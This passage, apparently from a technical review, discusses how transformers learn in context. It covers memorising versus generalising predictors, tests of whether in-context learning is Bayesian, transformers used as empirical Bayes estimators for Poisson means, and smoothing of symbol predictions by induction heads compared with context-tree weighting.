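In these theories, every training sequence has a newly drawn task. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues instead drew a fixed set of $M$ weight vectors and reused them throughout training. Each problem had eight variables, up to 16 examples and some noise.

As with the Markov chains, the Bayes predictor for this training family is a memorising predictor, which uses a weighted average of the $M$ stored weight vectors. The generalising predictor is ridge regression, which suits the full Gaussian distribution that the $M$ vectors were drawn from. In one dimension, if the stored weights were 1 and 3 and a new task had a weight of 2.2, the memorising predictor would converge to 3 as it received more examples, while ridge would approach 2.2.

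With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression. When the number of tasks was fixed below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768, training on more sequences made the transformer more like the memorising predictor. Above that threshold, more training made it more like ridge regression, even though the memorising predictor still had a lower loss on the training tasks.

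In terms of the loss identity, these networks still had a gap to Bayes on their training family, and their performance on new tasks depended on that gap. One possible reason is that they stored the weight vectors only approximately. To test this, Raventós and colleagues blurred each stored vector in the memorising predictor, choosing the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this blurred predictor. The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of variables doubled, whereas the number of vectors needed to cover all possible directions grows exponentially. Penalising large weights lowered the threshold, and making a small network larger raised it.

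### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tried to predict which of the two predictors a network will resemble. They studied linear regression, classification, and a problem of estimating the mix of coloured balls in an urn. They modelled the network's output as a weighted average of the memorising predictor $M$ and the generalising predictor $G$:

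$$\hat p = \sigma(\eta)\,M + (1-\sigma(\eta))\,G, \qquad \eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K.$$

The function $\sigma(\eta) = 1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ turns $\eta$ into a weight between 0 and 1, and $N$ is now the number of training steps. $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks, and $\Delta K$ is how much more complex it is. To calculate $\Delta K$, the researchers estimated each predictor's complexity by compressing its code and data, raised each estimate to a power $\beta$, and took the difference. They fitted only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the network's outputs.

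Early in training, the complexity term dominates and favours the generalising predictor. As training continues, the loss term grows and can eventually outweigh it, favouring the memorising predictor. With more tasks, the memorising predictor has more to store and a smaller advantage in loss, so the switch to memorising takes longer. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the complexity difference alone would quadruple the training time before the switch.

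After fitting, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variation in the regression networks' predictions, including under conditions not used in the fit. That is impressive for three parameters, but the result concerns outputs on the training tasks and doesn't show that a network trades off complexity against loss. In Gibson and colleagues' work on the four Markov-chain circuits, slowing the induction head's growth moved the threshold without changing either predictor's loss or complexity, so a complete account has to include how quickly each circuit develops.

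The two studies also disagree about what happens when there are many tasks. Raventós and colleagues found that further training only brings the network closer to the generalising predictor, but Wurgaft and colleagues found that the network slowly drifts towards memorising, at least in the urn problem. Both studies trained networks for a finite time, so neither can show whether a network above the threshold would keep generalising however long it was trained.

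### In-context learning that fades

A network can also lose the ability to learn from its input. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) gave a two-layer attention-only transformer two labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a third image to label. One of the first two always showed the same character as the third. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either copy the label from the matching image or recall it from training.

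To find out which it did, they swapped the two labels in the input. Early in training, the network followed the swapped labels, so it was learning from the input. Later, it gave the label it had learned in training, but it could do so only if that label appeared somewhere in the input. Its final strategy therefore used both memory and context.

The two strategies shared most of the second layer. When Singh and colleagues replaced that layer's weights in earlier versions of the network with those from the end of training, the network still behaved much as before. The change was in the first layer, where heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. The slow development of the final strategy had also helped in-context learning to appear. In-context learning persisted when the matching images were identical, rather than two drawings of the same character.

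### Is this Bayesian inference?

Raventós and colleagues call a network that behaves like ridge regression non-Bayesian, because its predictions differ from those of the Bayes predictor for its training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that ridge regression is the Bayes predictor for the wider task distribution. Both groups agree about the network's behaviour, so we can test whether a network is Bayesian only if we specify a task family.

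*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses a test that doesn't depend on the exact prior. The test applies to exchangeable data, where the order of the observations doesn't affect their probability. A Bayes predictor for such data has the martingale property, which means that if it generates further observations and then predicts again using them, its prediction stays the same on average, because the observations it generated contain no new information.

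After three heads in four tosses, the add-one rule gives 4/6. If it invents a fifth toss, its next prediction is 5/7 after heads and 4/7 after tails, and

$$\tfrac46 \times \tfrac57 + \tfrac26 \times \tfrac47 = \tfrac46.$$

A predictor that always predicts halfway between the raw frequency and 1/2 fails because its average prediction drops from 0.625 to 0.6125 after one invented toss.

Falck and colleagues tested language models released between 2020 and 2023, including Llama 2, Mistral 7B and GPT-4. Given 50 coin tosses, most of the models stayed within the expected range when they generated 25 more, but the models deviated more often when they generated 100. On numbers from a Gaussian distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated. In Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, uncertainty also shrank more slowly with extra data than it should have. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning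 in these models is not Bayesian.

The results rule out exact Bayesian prediction for exchangeable data, but they are weaker evidence against an approximate version. Falck and colleagues limited most tests to short continuations because small errors accumulate. For example, a 1% chance of an error at each step becomes a 63% chance of at least one error over 100 steps. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also been trained to follow instructions, so the loss identity for next-token prediction doesn't cover all of their training.

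A more basic problem is that text isn't exchangeable. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) explains that a model can be equivalent to Bayesian inference over independent draws only if it treats the data as exchangeable. A Bayes predictor for text should give some probability to patterns and trends even in a list of coin tosses, so it could fail the test. Xie and colleagues' models were also sensitive to the order of examples, although the theory behind them is Bayesian.

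*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that such failures refute exact equivalence, but argues that a model's total log loss can still be close to a Bayes predictor's. This follows from the loss identity, since small divergences at each step add up to a small excess loss. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) instead uses the martingale property to define a language model's uncertainty from its own sequence of answers, without assuming exchangeability.

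Even a perfect match with the Bayes predictor wouldn't show that a network computes a posterior over tasks. *Position* (2025) notes that prior-data fitted networks approximate the final prediction without first producing a posterior. The add-one rule likewise needs only two counts, not a distribution over possible biases. *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?* (Reuter, Rudner and colleagues, 2025) describes transformers that produce posterior samples similar in quality to those from MCMC, but they were trained to do so. For a network trained only to predict, interventions like Gibson and colleagues' swap of the task vector would give better evidence.

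## Estimating Poisson means: why a transformer can beat the classical estimators

In most of the regression experiments above, a classical method was already optimal, so a network could at best match it. Estimating Poisson means leaves more room for improvement. Statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1950s, yet a transformer with only about 25,000 weights is often more accurate than their best estimator.

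Suppose we know how many goals each player in a hockey league scored last season, and we want to estimate each player's underlying scoring rate. The top scorer was probably lucky as well as good, so an estimate lower than the obvious one, the player's own count, would be better. How much lower depends on how much the rates vary between players. Empirical Bayes methods estimate this variation from the counts.

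### The Bayes formula

Each count comes from a Poisson distribution with its own hidden mean $\theta$, so a count of $x$ has probability $e^{-\theta}\theta^x/x!$. The means are independent draws from the same unknown prior $G$. Given $n$ counts, the task is to estimate all $n$ means with the smallest expected squared error.

If we knew the prior, the best estimate would be the posterior mean. Let $f(x)$ be the probability of a count of $x$, averaged over the prior:

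$$f(x)=\int \frac{e^{-\theta}\theta^x}{x!}\,dG(\theta), \qquad \hat\theta(x)=\frac{1}{f(x)}\int \theta\,\frac{e^{-\theta}\theta^x}{x!}\,dG(\theta).$$

Since $\theta\cdot\theta^x/x! = (x+1)\,\theta^{x+1}/(x+1)!$, the integral on the right equals $(x+1)f(x+1)$, and so

$$\hat\theta(x) = (x+1)\,\frac{f(x+1)}{f(x)}.$$

For example, if the means are 0.5 or 3 with equal probability, then $f(0)=0.328$ and $f(1)=0.226$, and the estimate for a count of 0 is 0.226/0.328, or about 0.69. The formula uses only the probabilities of the counts, which we can estimate from observed counts without knowing the hidden means.

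In this problem, the source of the data is the prior, so regret is an estimator's expected squared error minus that of this formula with the true prior.

The prior doesn't have to describe a real random process. *Empirical Bayes for the Reluctant Frequentist* (2024) states a theorem for a fixed list of means. If a rule estimates each mean using only that mean's count, the rule's average error over the list equals its expected error under a prior that picks means at random from the list.

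### Three classical estimators

In 1956, the statistician Herbert Robbins proposed replacing the probabilities in the Bayes formula with observed frequencies. If $N(x)$ is the number of times $x$ occurs, Robbins' estimate is $(x+1)N(x+1)/N(x)$. The table compares it with two later methods on ten counts. The last column shows the Bayes estimates if each mean is 0.5 or 3 with equal probability.

| Count | Times it occurs | Robbins | Monotone | NPMLE | Bayes, means of 0.5 or 3 |
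|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.33 | 0.80 | 1.04 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.44 | 2.37 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 4.00 | 1.90 | 2.98 |

Robbins' estimates for 0 and 1 are reasonable, but those for 2 and 4 are absurd. Both are zero because 3 and 5 don't occur in the data, so the formula multiplies by zero. The largest count in every dataset gets an estimate of zero for the same reason.

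Robbins' method works well when both frequencies are large. *Quasi-Bayes empirical Bayes* (Favaro and Fortini, 2024) analysed 166,783 tweets, of which 40,259 had no retweets in the first 30 seconds and 28,339 had one. These frequencies give a stable estimate of 0.70 for the tweets with none. On 100 simulated counts, however, the method had a regret of 9.5, when the best possible error was 1.8.

The nonparametric maximum likelihood estimator (NPMLE) finds the prior that makes the observed counts most probable, without assuming anything about its shape, and puts that prior into the Bayes formula. For the ten counts, this prior has 63% of its weight on a mean of 0.60 and 37% on a mean of 1.97. The estimates therefore rise smoothly with the count and never exceed 1.97. On the 100 simulated counts, the NPMLE's regret was 0.05. On 400 counts, its regret was 1.3, compared with 4.5 for Robbins, so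 the NPMLE can also do badly on some datasets. It is also slow, because each new dataset requires solving an optimisation problem.

The monotone estimator avoids estimating a prior. It relies on the fact that a true Bayes estimate never falls as the count rises. For Poisson counts, $E[\theta\,h(X)] = E[X\,h(X-1)]$ for any estimator $h$, so the squared error of $h$ is, apart from a constant,

$$E\big[h(X)^2 - 2X\,h(X-1)\big].$$

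We can average this over the observed counts without knowing any of the means. If $h$ can be any function, minimising the average gives Robbins' formula. The monotone estimator minimises the same average among functions that never decrease. In the example, Robbins' estimate falls from 1.33 for a count of 1 to 0 for a count of 2, so the monotone estimator replaces both with their weighted average, (3 × 1.33 + 2 × 0)/5 = 0.8.

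### A transformer trained on random priors

In *Solving Empirical Bayes via Transformers*, Teh, Jabbour and Polyanskiy (2025) trained transformers on this problem using only artificial data. For each dataset, they drew 512 means between 0 and 50 and then one Poisson count for each mean. The network received the counts, and training minimised the squared error of its estimates of the means.

The means came from two sources. The first was a random prior, made by passing uniform random numbers through small neural networks with random weights. The second was a Dirichlet process, in which each new mean either repeats an earlier one or takes a fresh value. The chance of a fresh value starts at 100% and falls to 50% by the 51st mean, so these datasets contain many repeated means.

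The two main networks had 18 and 24 layers. Each used one set of weights for the first half of its layers and another for the second half, which kept the total to about 25,600 weights. Like Müller and colleagues, the researchers left out positional information. They also removed the causal mask, so every position could use all the counts.

Teh and colleagues tested the networks on three kinds of prior. The hardest prior is the one over means between 0 and 50 that leaves the largest error even for an estimator that is given the prior. The table shows which method had the lower average regret.

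| Test priors | 128 to 512 counts | 1,024 counts | 2,048 counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New priors from random neural networks | Both transformers beat the NPMLE | Both transformers beat the NPMLE | NPMLE beats the 18-layer network and roughly ties with the 24-layer one |
| Hardest prior | Both transformers beat the NPMLE | NPMLE beats only the 24-layer network | NPMLE beats both |
| Random weights on a fixed grid of means | Both transformers beat the NPMLE (tested at 512 only) | Both transformers beat the NPMLE | Both transformers beat the NPMLE |

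On the grid priors, which were not used in training, the transformers had at most half the NPMLE's regret. The other methods were much worse. With 512 counts from the neural-network priors, the monotone estimator had a regret of 5.6, and using each raw count as the estimate gave 14.8.

The networks also performed fairly well when the range of means was unknown. When Teh and colleagues varied the largest possible mean between 10 and 150 during training, regret on the original test rose by 18.5% for the 18-layer network and 23.4% for the 24-layer network, but stayed below the NPMLE's.

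The transformers' advantage over the NPMLE on the neural-network priors is not very surprising, because they had trained on priors of this kind and the NPMLE assumes nothing about the prior. Their success on unfamiliar priors needs another explanation.

### Hockey, baseball and books

The same networks then predicted real counts without retraining. For hockey, they used each player's goals in one season to predict the player's goals in the next, over 29 seasons. For baseball, they predicted the rest of a season from its first fifth for batting and its first sixth for pitching. For nearly 18,000 books, they used word counts from roughly the first 2,000 words to predict the counts in the rest of the book. The table shows the percentage reduction in root-mean-square error compared with using the raw counts.

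| Data | Robbins | Monotone | NPMLE | 18 layers | 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hockey, all players | −30.55 | 1.46 | 3.24 | 3.51 | 3.46 |
| Hockey, defenders | −19.54 | 3.19 | 6.48 | 7.25 | 7.41 |
| Baseball, batting | −32.80 | 2.50 | 4.30 | 4.45 | 4.58 |
| Baseball, pitching | −21.71 | 2.51 | 4.70 | 4.89 | 4.95 |
| Books | −4.58 | 9.38 | 10.82 | 10.38 | 11.43 |

The transformers' lead over the NPMLE is small. For hockey as a whole it could easily be chance, but it is statistically clear for defenders alone and for baseball. On the book data, the 18-layer network did worse than the NPMLE, and a paired test found no clear difference between the 24-layer network and the NPMLE.

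Small gains here are consistent with halving the regret on artificial data, because these errors include all the luck in the later season or the rest of the book, which no estimator can predict. Regret excludes such unavoidable error.

The difference in speed was much larger. The NPMLE took about 110 seconds to process 192 datasets of 512 counts, and the transformers were about a hundred times faster. The monotone estimator was about as fast as the transformers, but less accurate.

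### What the probes rule out

Teh and colleagues also asked whether the networks work like Robbins' method or the NPMLE. At each layer, they trained probes for $N(x)$, the frequency that Robbins' formula uses, and for the NPMLE's estimate of $f(x)$. Both quantities became harder to read in later layers, while the count $x$ was easy to read throughout. The researchers concluded that the networks use neither method.

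That is probably right, but the probes are weaker evidence for it than the outputs. On the hockey and baseball data, Robbins' method predicted much less accurately than the raw counts, while the networks predicted more accurately than the raw counts. Probe scores could also fall in a network that uses a quantity early on and then discards it.

In fact, a transformer that computes Robbins' estimator could behave this way. Teh and colleagues constructed one in which a single attention layer computes

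$$r = \frac{N(x)}{N(x) + (x+1)N(x+1)},$$

by giving each token equal to $x+1$ a weight $x+1$ times as large as each token equal to $x$. An MLP then converts $r$ into $1/r - 1$, which is Robbins' estimate. For a count of 0 in the example, $r$ is 4/7 and the estimate is 0.75. Once the network has $r$, it no longer needs $N(x)$.

The probe results are therefore evidence against two candidates, but they don't identify the method the networks use. One clue is that each network, because of its shared weights, repeats one operation 9 or 12 times and then another the same number of times. That design would suit an iterative method, but the study didn't test for one.

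### Why a simple random prior is enough

Cannella, Teh and colleagues (2026) ask in *Universal priors* why a network trained on one collection of priors can adapt to others. They analyse the training family's exact Bayes estimator, which averages over possible priors, rather than a trained network.

A very simple family of priors is provably enough. Each prior in it has $k$ means drawn uniformly between 0 and the largest allowed value $A$, with weights drawn uniformly from all combinations that add up to one. The number $k$ only has to grow in proportion to $\log n/\log\log n$.

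So few points can suffice because Poisson noise hides most of a prior's detail. If two priors agree on the averages of $\theta, \theta^2, \dots, \theta^L$, with $L > 2eA$, the probabilities they give to any set of counts differ by at most $(2eA/L)^L$. For $A=1$ and $L=10$, this is about 0.002. A prior with only $L$ points can match all of those averages for any other prior.

A small example shows how the estimator adapts. Suppose there are only two candidate priors, equally likely beforehand. Under the equal-means prior, every mean is 1.1. Under the two-means prior, half of the means are 0.5 and half are 3. The ten counts from the earlier table are 1.94 times as probable under the equal-means prior, so that prior gets 66% of the weight. The estimate for the count of 4 is then

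$$0.66 \times 1.1 + 0.34 \times 2.98 \approx 1.74.$$

This estimate depends on all ten counts because they all affect the weights. With a hundred counts in the same proportions, the ratio would be $1.94^{10}$, or more than 700, and the estimate would be very close to 1.1.

With a whole family of priors, the same process is called posterior contraction. As counts accumulate, priors that predict them badly lose weight exponentially fast. The posterior concentrates on priors that give counts nearly the same probabilities as the true prior does, and the estimates approach those of someone who knows the true prior. This works for every true prior supported between 0 and $A$ if the training family gives enough probability to priors close to it, as the simple random family does.

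Cannella and colleagues prove that the regret of this estimator is at most

$$C\,\frac{(\log n)^3}{n\,(\log\log n)^2}, \qquad \text{while the best possible rate is} \qquad \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{\log n}{\log\log n}\right)^2.$$

The constant $C$ depends on $A$. The bound exceeds the best possible rate by a factor of $\log n$, where the best possible rate is the lowest that any estimator can guarantee for every prior.

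This explains why a network can do well on unfamiliar priors, but not why it beats the NPMLE. Earlier work proved that the NPMLE reaches the best possible rate, so the transformers' advantage must come from something the rates don't capture, such as the constants or how the estimators behave on a few hundred counts.

### How the NPMLE falls short

An estimator is inadmissible if another estimator has an expected error that is no higher under any prior and lower under at least one. Cannella and colleagues prove that the NPMLE-based estimator is inadmissible when $A$ is a whole number of at least 3. The exact Bayes estimator is admissible for any training family except the trivial one in which every mean is always zero.

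The weakness shows up when all the counts are equal. If every count is 3, the NPMLE puts the entire prior on 3 and estimates every mean as exactly 3. Means spread around 3 could also have produced these counts, but the NPMLE gives that possibility no weight.

The proof uses a theorem that every admissible estimator is a limit of Bayes estimators. Take $A=3$. To agree with the NPMLE, such a limit would have to give 1 when all the counts are 1, 2 when they are all 2, and 3 when they are all 3. No mean can exceed 3, so an average estimate of 3 requires nearly all the weight to be on priors that give 3 for a count of 3. Those priors also give 3 for a count of 2, unless they are concentrated almost entirely at zero. The requirement for counts of 1 rules out that exception, so no limit of Bayes estimators can meet all three requirements.

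An inadmissible estimator may be only slightly worse than the one that beats it. But the proof suggests why the transformers may do better. The NPMLE uses one prior as if it were certain, whereas a Bayes estimator averages over all the priors that fit. With only a few hundred counts, many different priors fit almost equally well.

### Do the networks match exact Bayes?

The theory applies to a trained network only if it is close to the exact Bayes estimator. That estimator is hard to compute for the full random family, so Cannella and colleagues tested networks trained on 2, 5 or 10 fixed priors. With so few priors, the exact answer is a short weighted average like the one above. The gap between the networks' estimates and the exact ones was much smaller than the gap between the exact ones and the estimates made by an estimator that knows the true prior.

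This is good evidence that transformers can learn to weigh a few known priors. It is weaker evidence about the full family, where a network can't store the priors and has to infer their shape from the counts. Cannella and colleagues trained a network on the full family, with $A=50$, ten points per prior and 512 counts. It had lower regret than the NPMLE at that length on both kinds of random prior from the earlier study. This shows that training on the full family works in practice, but not how close the network is to exact Bayes.

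The theory also predicts more specifically how the network handles inputs longer than those in training. Without positional information, its estimate for a count can depend only on that count and on the proportions of the different counts in the dataset, so repeating the whole dataset ten times doesn't change the estimate. An ideal network trained on datasets of ten counts would therefore treat a hundred counts in the same proportions as if they were ten. In the example with two candidate priors, the ratio would stay at 1.94, and the estimate for a count of 4 would stay at 1.74 instead of moving to 1.1.

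In general, a network trained on $n$ counts and tested on $n_{\text{test}}$ should use a weakened, or fractional, posterior:

$$p(G \mid X) \;\propto\; p(G)\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n_{\text{test}}} f_G(X_i)\right)^{n/n_{\text{test}}}.$$

Longer inputs still help, because their proportions are closer to the true probabilities. But the network's estimates still reflect as much uncertainty about the prior as if there were only $n$ counts, so the bound on its regret stays near $1/n$ instead of falling to $1/n_{\text{test}}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. This fits the earlier results, in which the NPMLE often caught up with the transformers or overtook them at 2,048 counts, four times the training length.

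Cannella and colleagues tested the prediction on networks trained on two priors. They compared the networks' outputs with the exact estimates for a range of exponents. For each combination of training and test lengths, the best match was at an exponent close to $n/n_{\text{test}}$. This is stronger evidence than low regret alone, because a network that used the counts in some other way would be unlikely to match that exponent.

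### Transformer or statistics?

The theory doesn't explain how training brings a network close to the exact Bayes estimator. Cannella and colleagues do give a number of training datasets that would be sufficient, but it grows faster than any power of $n$:

$$M = \exp\!\left(C'\,\frac{(\log n)^2}{\log\log n}\right).$$

If the unknown constant $C'$ were 1, going from 512 to 1,024 counts would multiply the required number by about 35. The true requirement may be much smaller, since this calculation doesn't use the transformer's structure and allows for any estimator that ignores the order of the counts. The proof also doesn't cover the experiment with ten points per prior, because with $A=50$ the argument about matching averages works only if $L$ is greater than 271.

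The theory is about a Bayes estimator, which can also be computed without a transformer. In *Compound decisions and empirical Bayes via Bayesian nonparametrics*, Ignatiadis and Kankanala (2026) computed one for a closely related problem, in which each observation equals its hidden mean plus Gaussian noise. They put a Dirichlet process prior, with some smoothing, on the unknown distribution of means. For each dataset, they ran 15,000 rounds of Gibbs sampling, a form of MCMC, and discarded the first 5,000. The table shows some of their results for 200 observations. "Coverage" is how often a 95% interval contained the true mean.

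| Distribution of the means | Error if the distribution is known | NPMLE error | Bayes error | NPMLE coverage | Bayes coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 71% | 94% |
| Gamma | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 67% | 95% |
| Two clusters | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 70% | 94% |
| Two exact values | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 38% | 99% |

The root-mean-square errors differ only slightly, but for the gamma distribution the Bayes estimator has about a third of the NPMLE's regret, calculated by squaring the rounded errors and subtracting the unavoidable error. Bayesian averaging alone can therefore produce an improvement as large as the one Teh and colleagues found. The Bayes estimator did worse than the NPMLE when there were only two exact values, probably because its prior favoured smooth distributions. A transformer trained on unsuitable priors would have the same problem.

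For Poisson counts, Favaro and Fortini (2026), in *Merging of Bayes and quasi-Bayes empirical Bayes procedures for Poisson compound decisions*, prove a similar regret bound for a Dirichlet process estimator, of order $(\log n)^3/(n\log\log n)$, when the true prior is continuous and keeps away from zero. They also study a fast approximation that updates its estimate of the prior after each count:

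$$G_n = (1-\alpha_n)\,G_{n-1} + \alpha_n\,G_{n-1}(\,\cdot \mid X_n),$$

where $G_{n-1}(\,\cdot \mid X_n)$ is the posterior after seeing only the new count, and the step size $\alpha_n$ shrinks over time. Its proven rate is much slower, but in simulations its accuracy was comparable to that of the full Bayes estimator at a fraction of the cost. A transformer is therefore not the only way to avoid slow sampling.

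The most informative comparison would be to run a sampler with the transformers' own training priors on the same Poisson datasets. The loss identity already determines the result on average over the training family. Any gain in accuracy over the NPMLE there comes from the choice of priors and from averaging over them, while the network itself contributes speed. On priors unlike those used in training, the network's approximation errors could either help or hurt, so the experiment is needed to find out.

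A sampler would also provide intervals, for which Ignatiadis and Kankanala found the largest advantage over the NPMLE. The current transformers can't provide intervals because they output only a single estimate for each mean.

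## Predicting symbol sequences: counting, smoothing and shared structure

The Poisson networks output one number for each count, but a network that predicts symbols has to give a probability to every possible next symbol. Like Robbins' formula, classical methods for this problem start from observed frequencies and run into trouble because many of the frequencies they need are zero. Each way of handling these zeros amounts to a different assumption about the source. A transformer can learn from its training tasks which assumption to make.

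### Counting and smoothing

An n-gram is a run of $n$ symbols. An n-gram predictor takes the last $n-1$ symbols as its context and predicts the next symbol from the frequencies of the symbols that followed the same context earlier. A unigram predictor has no context, a bigram predictor has one symbol of context, and a trigram predictor has two.

In the earlier sequence A B A C A B A, with A, B and C as the only possible symbols, the bigram predictor gives B a probability of 2/3 and C a probability of 1/3 after the final A. The trigram predictor uses the context B A, which has occurred only once before and was followed by C, so it gives C a probability of 1. A longer context can carry more information, but there are fewer observations of it. Both predictors also give A a probability of zero, so if the next symbol is A, their loss in bits is infinite.

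Methods that avoid this are called smoothing methods. Additive smoothing adds a constant to every count, as the add-one rule does. It uses no information from other contexts, so it gives the same probability to every symbol that hasn't yet followed A, however common that symbol is elsewhere.

Jelinek–Mercer smoothing mixes the frequencies for different context lengths:

$$\hat p(m) = \lambda_0\,\hat p_0(m) + \lambda_1\,\hat p_1(m) + \dots + \lambda_k\,\hat p_k(m).$$

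Here $\hat p_i(m)$ is how often symbol $m$ has followed the last $i$ symbols, and the weights $\lambda_i$ sum to one. Katz back-off instead uses the longest context that has occurred before and moves to a shorter one only when necessary. Kneser–Ney smoothing subtracts a fixed discount from each nonzero count and distributes the freed probability according to a shorter context.

| Method | A | B | C |
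|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram frequencies | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Trigram frequencies | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bigram counts plus one | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 70% bigram, 30% unigram | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Kneser–Ney, one symbol of context, discount of 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.21 |

### Letting the data choose the context length

Jelinek–Mercer smoothing requires choosing the weights, often by testing them on other data. Context-tree weighting, which information theorists developed for data compression in the 1990s, calculates the weights from the sequence itself.

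Suppose that, before seeing the sequence, we think it equally likely that the next symbol depends on the current one or that it doesn't. We score each possibility by the probability that add-one predictions would have given to the six symbols after the first. If the next symbol depends on the current one, the three symbols that followed an A (B, C and B) have probability 1/3 × 1/4 × 2/5 = 1/30. The two that followed a B have probability 1/6, and the one that followed a C has probability 1/3. The product is 1/540. If the next symbol doesn't depend on the current one, the same six symbols have probability 1/1680. The first possibility therefore gets 76% of the weight, and the weighted mixture of the two predictions gives B a probability of 0.46, C 0.31 and A 0.23. In a longer sequence with the same pattern, the first possibility's weight would soon be close to 100%.

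The full method allows a different context length in each part of the sequence. After a B, one symbol of context may be enough, while after an A, the symbol before it may matter too. This is a variable-order Markov chain, and we can draw its contexts as a tree that branches wherever an earlier symbol matters. For each context $s$, let $p^e_s$ be the probability that smoothed predictions give to all the symbols that followed $s$. The method then works from the longest contexts to the shortest:

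$$p^w_s = \lambda\, p^e_s + (1-\lambda)\prod_q p^w_{qs},$$

where $qs$ is the context $s$ with the symbol $q$ in front of it, and $\lambda$ is the prior probability that the tree stops branching at $s$. At the maximum length, $p^w_s$ is just $p^e_s$. With three symbols and contexts of up to five, there are about $5.9 \times 10^{25}$ possible trees, but the recursion averages over all of them by visiting at most 364 contexts. The result is the exact Bayes prediction for this prior.

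Zhou, Tian and Diggavi (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Understanding Transformers’ In-Context Learning...*, rewrote the prediction as a weighted average of the smoothed predictions for each context length, a form that suits a transformer. Jelinek–Mercer smoothing also takes such an average, but here each weight is the posterior probability that the context length is the right one.

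### Smoothing inside an induction head

*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) showed that an induction head can smooth as well as count exact matches, because softmax attention gives some weight to positions that match only partly. The usual account of the circuit describes only the counting.

In the sequence A B A C A B A, five positions have two symbols before them to serve as context. The current context is B A. The context of the C matches it completely, the context of the second B (C A) matches only in the more recent symbol, and the contexts of the other three symbols, all As, don't match at all. Suppose each matching symbol multiplies a position's attention weight by 4. The weights are then 16 for the C, 4 for the B and 1 for each A, so the predicted probabilities are 0.70 for C, 0.17 for B and 0.13 for A. A very large multiplier would give C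 nearly all the probability, as trigram counts do, and a multiplier of 1 would make the head ignore the context.

D'Angelo and colleagues proved that this is a mixture of predictions from different context lengths. Unlike in Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, the weights depend on how often each kind of match occurs in the sequence. The mixture also includes predictions from matches with gaps, such as contexts where only the older symbol matches.

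A start token before the sequence allows a second kind of smoothing. Suppose the token's value is an equal mix of all the symbols, and the multiplier is so large that only exact matches count. With one symbol of context, the three earlier As are followed by B, C and B. If the start token gets three times the attention weight of each match, B's probability is (2 + 1)/(3 + 3) = 1/2, the same as with add-one smoothing.

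Pseudo-counts from the start token matter less as real matches accumulate, but partial matches would keep the same share of the attention if the sequence were ten times as long with the same proportions. The best multiplier therefore grows with sequence length. For one symbol of context, five possible symbols and an add-one prior, D'Angelo and colleagues' approximation gives a multiplier of about 13 at length 64 and about 205 at length 1,024.

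They trained two-layer networks on chains of five symbols in which the next symbol depends on the previous two. Some networks had only attention, and others were ordinary transformers with MLPs. They also tested a handwritten version of the circuit. There were two task families:

- **Independent contexts.** Each pair of symbols has its own next-symbol probabilities, drawn separately, so add-one smoothing is the Bayes predictor. Raw counts did badly on short sequences. The trained networks came close to the Bayes predictor, using partial matches when there was no start token and pseudo-counts when there was one.
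- **Related contexts.** Pairs that end in the same symbol have similar next-symbol probabilities. Here the trained networks clearly beat additive smoothing with every constant tested. The handwritten circuit did just as well with only two trainable numbers, one multiplier for each of the two context symbols.

The attention patterns fit this account. First-layer heads copied the symbols one and two places back. On independent contexts with a start token, the second layer attended to exact matches and the start token. On related contexts, it also attended to partial matches, and the networks gave more weight to a match on the more recent symbol than to a match on the older one. This weighting suits the data, because contexts that share the more recent symbol are the similar ones.

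Attention patterns are usually weak evidence, but they are stronger for the attention-only networks, which have no MLPs to transform the heads' outputs. The classical baselines, raw counts and additive smoothing, are easier to beat because they can't share information between contexts. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the networks would beat a well-tuned Jelinek–Mercer or Kneser–Ney predictor.

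### Transformers and context-tree weighting

Zhou and colleagues compared transformers with a much stronger baseline, context-tree weighting. They trained the transformers on sequences over a three-symbol alphabet, generated by 20,000 random context trees with contexts of up to five symbols, and tested them on new trees. Context-tree weighting used the true prior over trees, so no predictor could have a lower expected loss.

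A one-layer network did little better than unigram frequencies. Networks with two or more layers stayed fairly close to context-tree weighting throughout a window of 1,536 symbols, and extra layers helped slightly, up to about four. Kneser–Ney smoothing did much worse, even with an optimised discount. It missed some of the dependence on earlier symbols if its maximum context was too short, however much data it had, and a long enough maximum made it split the data among long contexts even where a short one would have been enough.

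As in the Poisson problem, the transformers had an advantage because of what they learned in training. They had learned that context lengths vary, while Kneser–Ney smoothing mostly relies on one length. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya et al., 2024) had reported a similar result. As Feder and Urbanke describe it, transformers and LSTMs trained on random tree sources both reached the loss of context-tree weighting, so attention isn't necessary to reach that loss.

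Attention-only networks did considerably worse on variable-order chains, although earlier work found they can learn chains with a fixed context length. This is probably because attention averages, so it produces proportions rather than counts. Two Bs out of three and 200 out of 300 give the same proportion, but the second is much better evidence that this context length is the right one.

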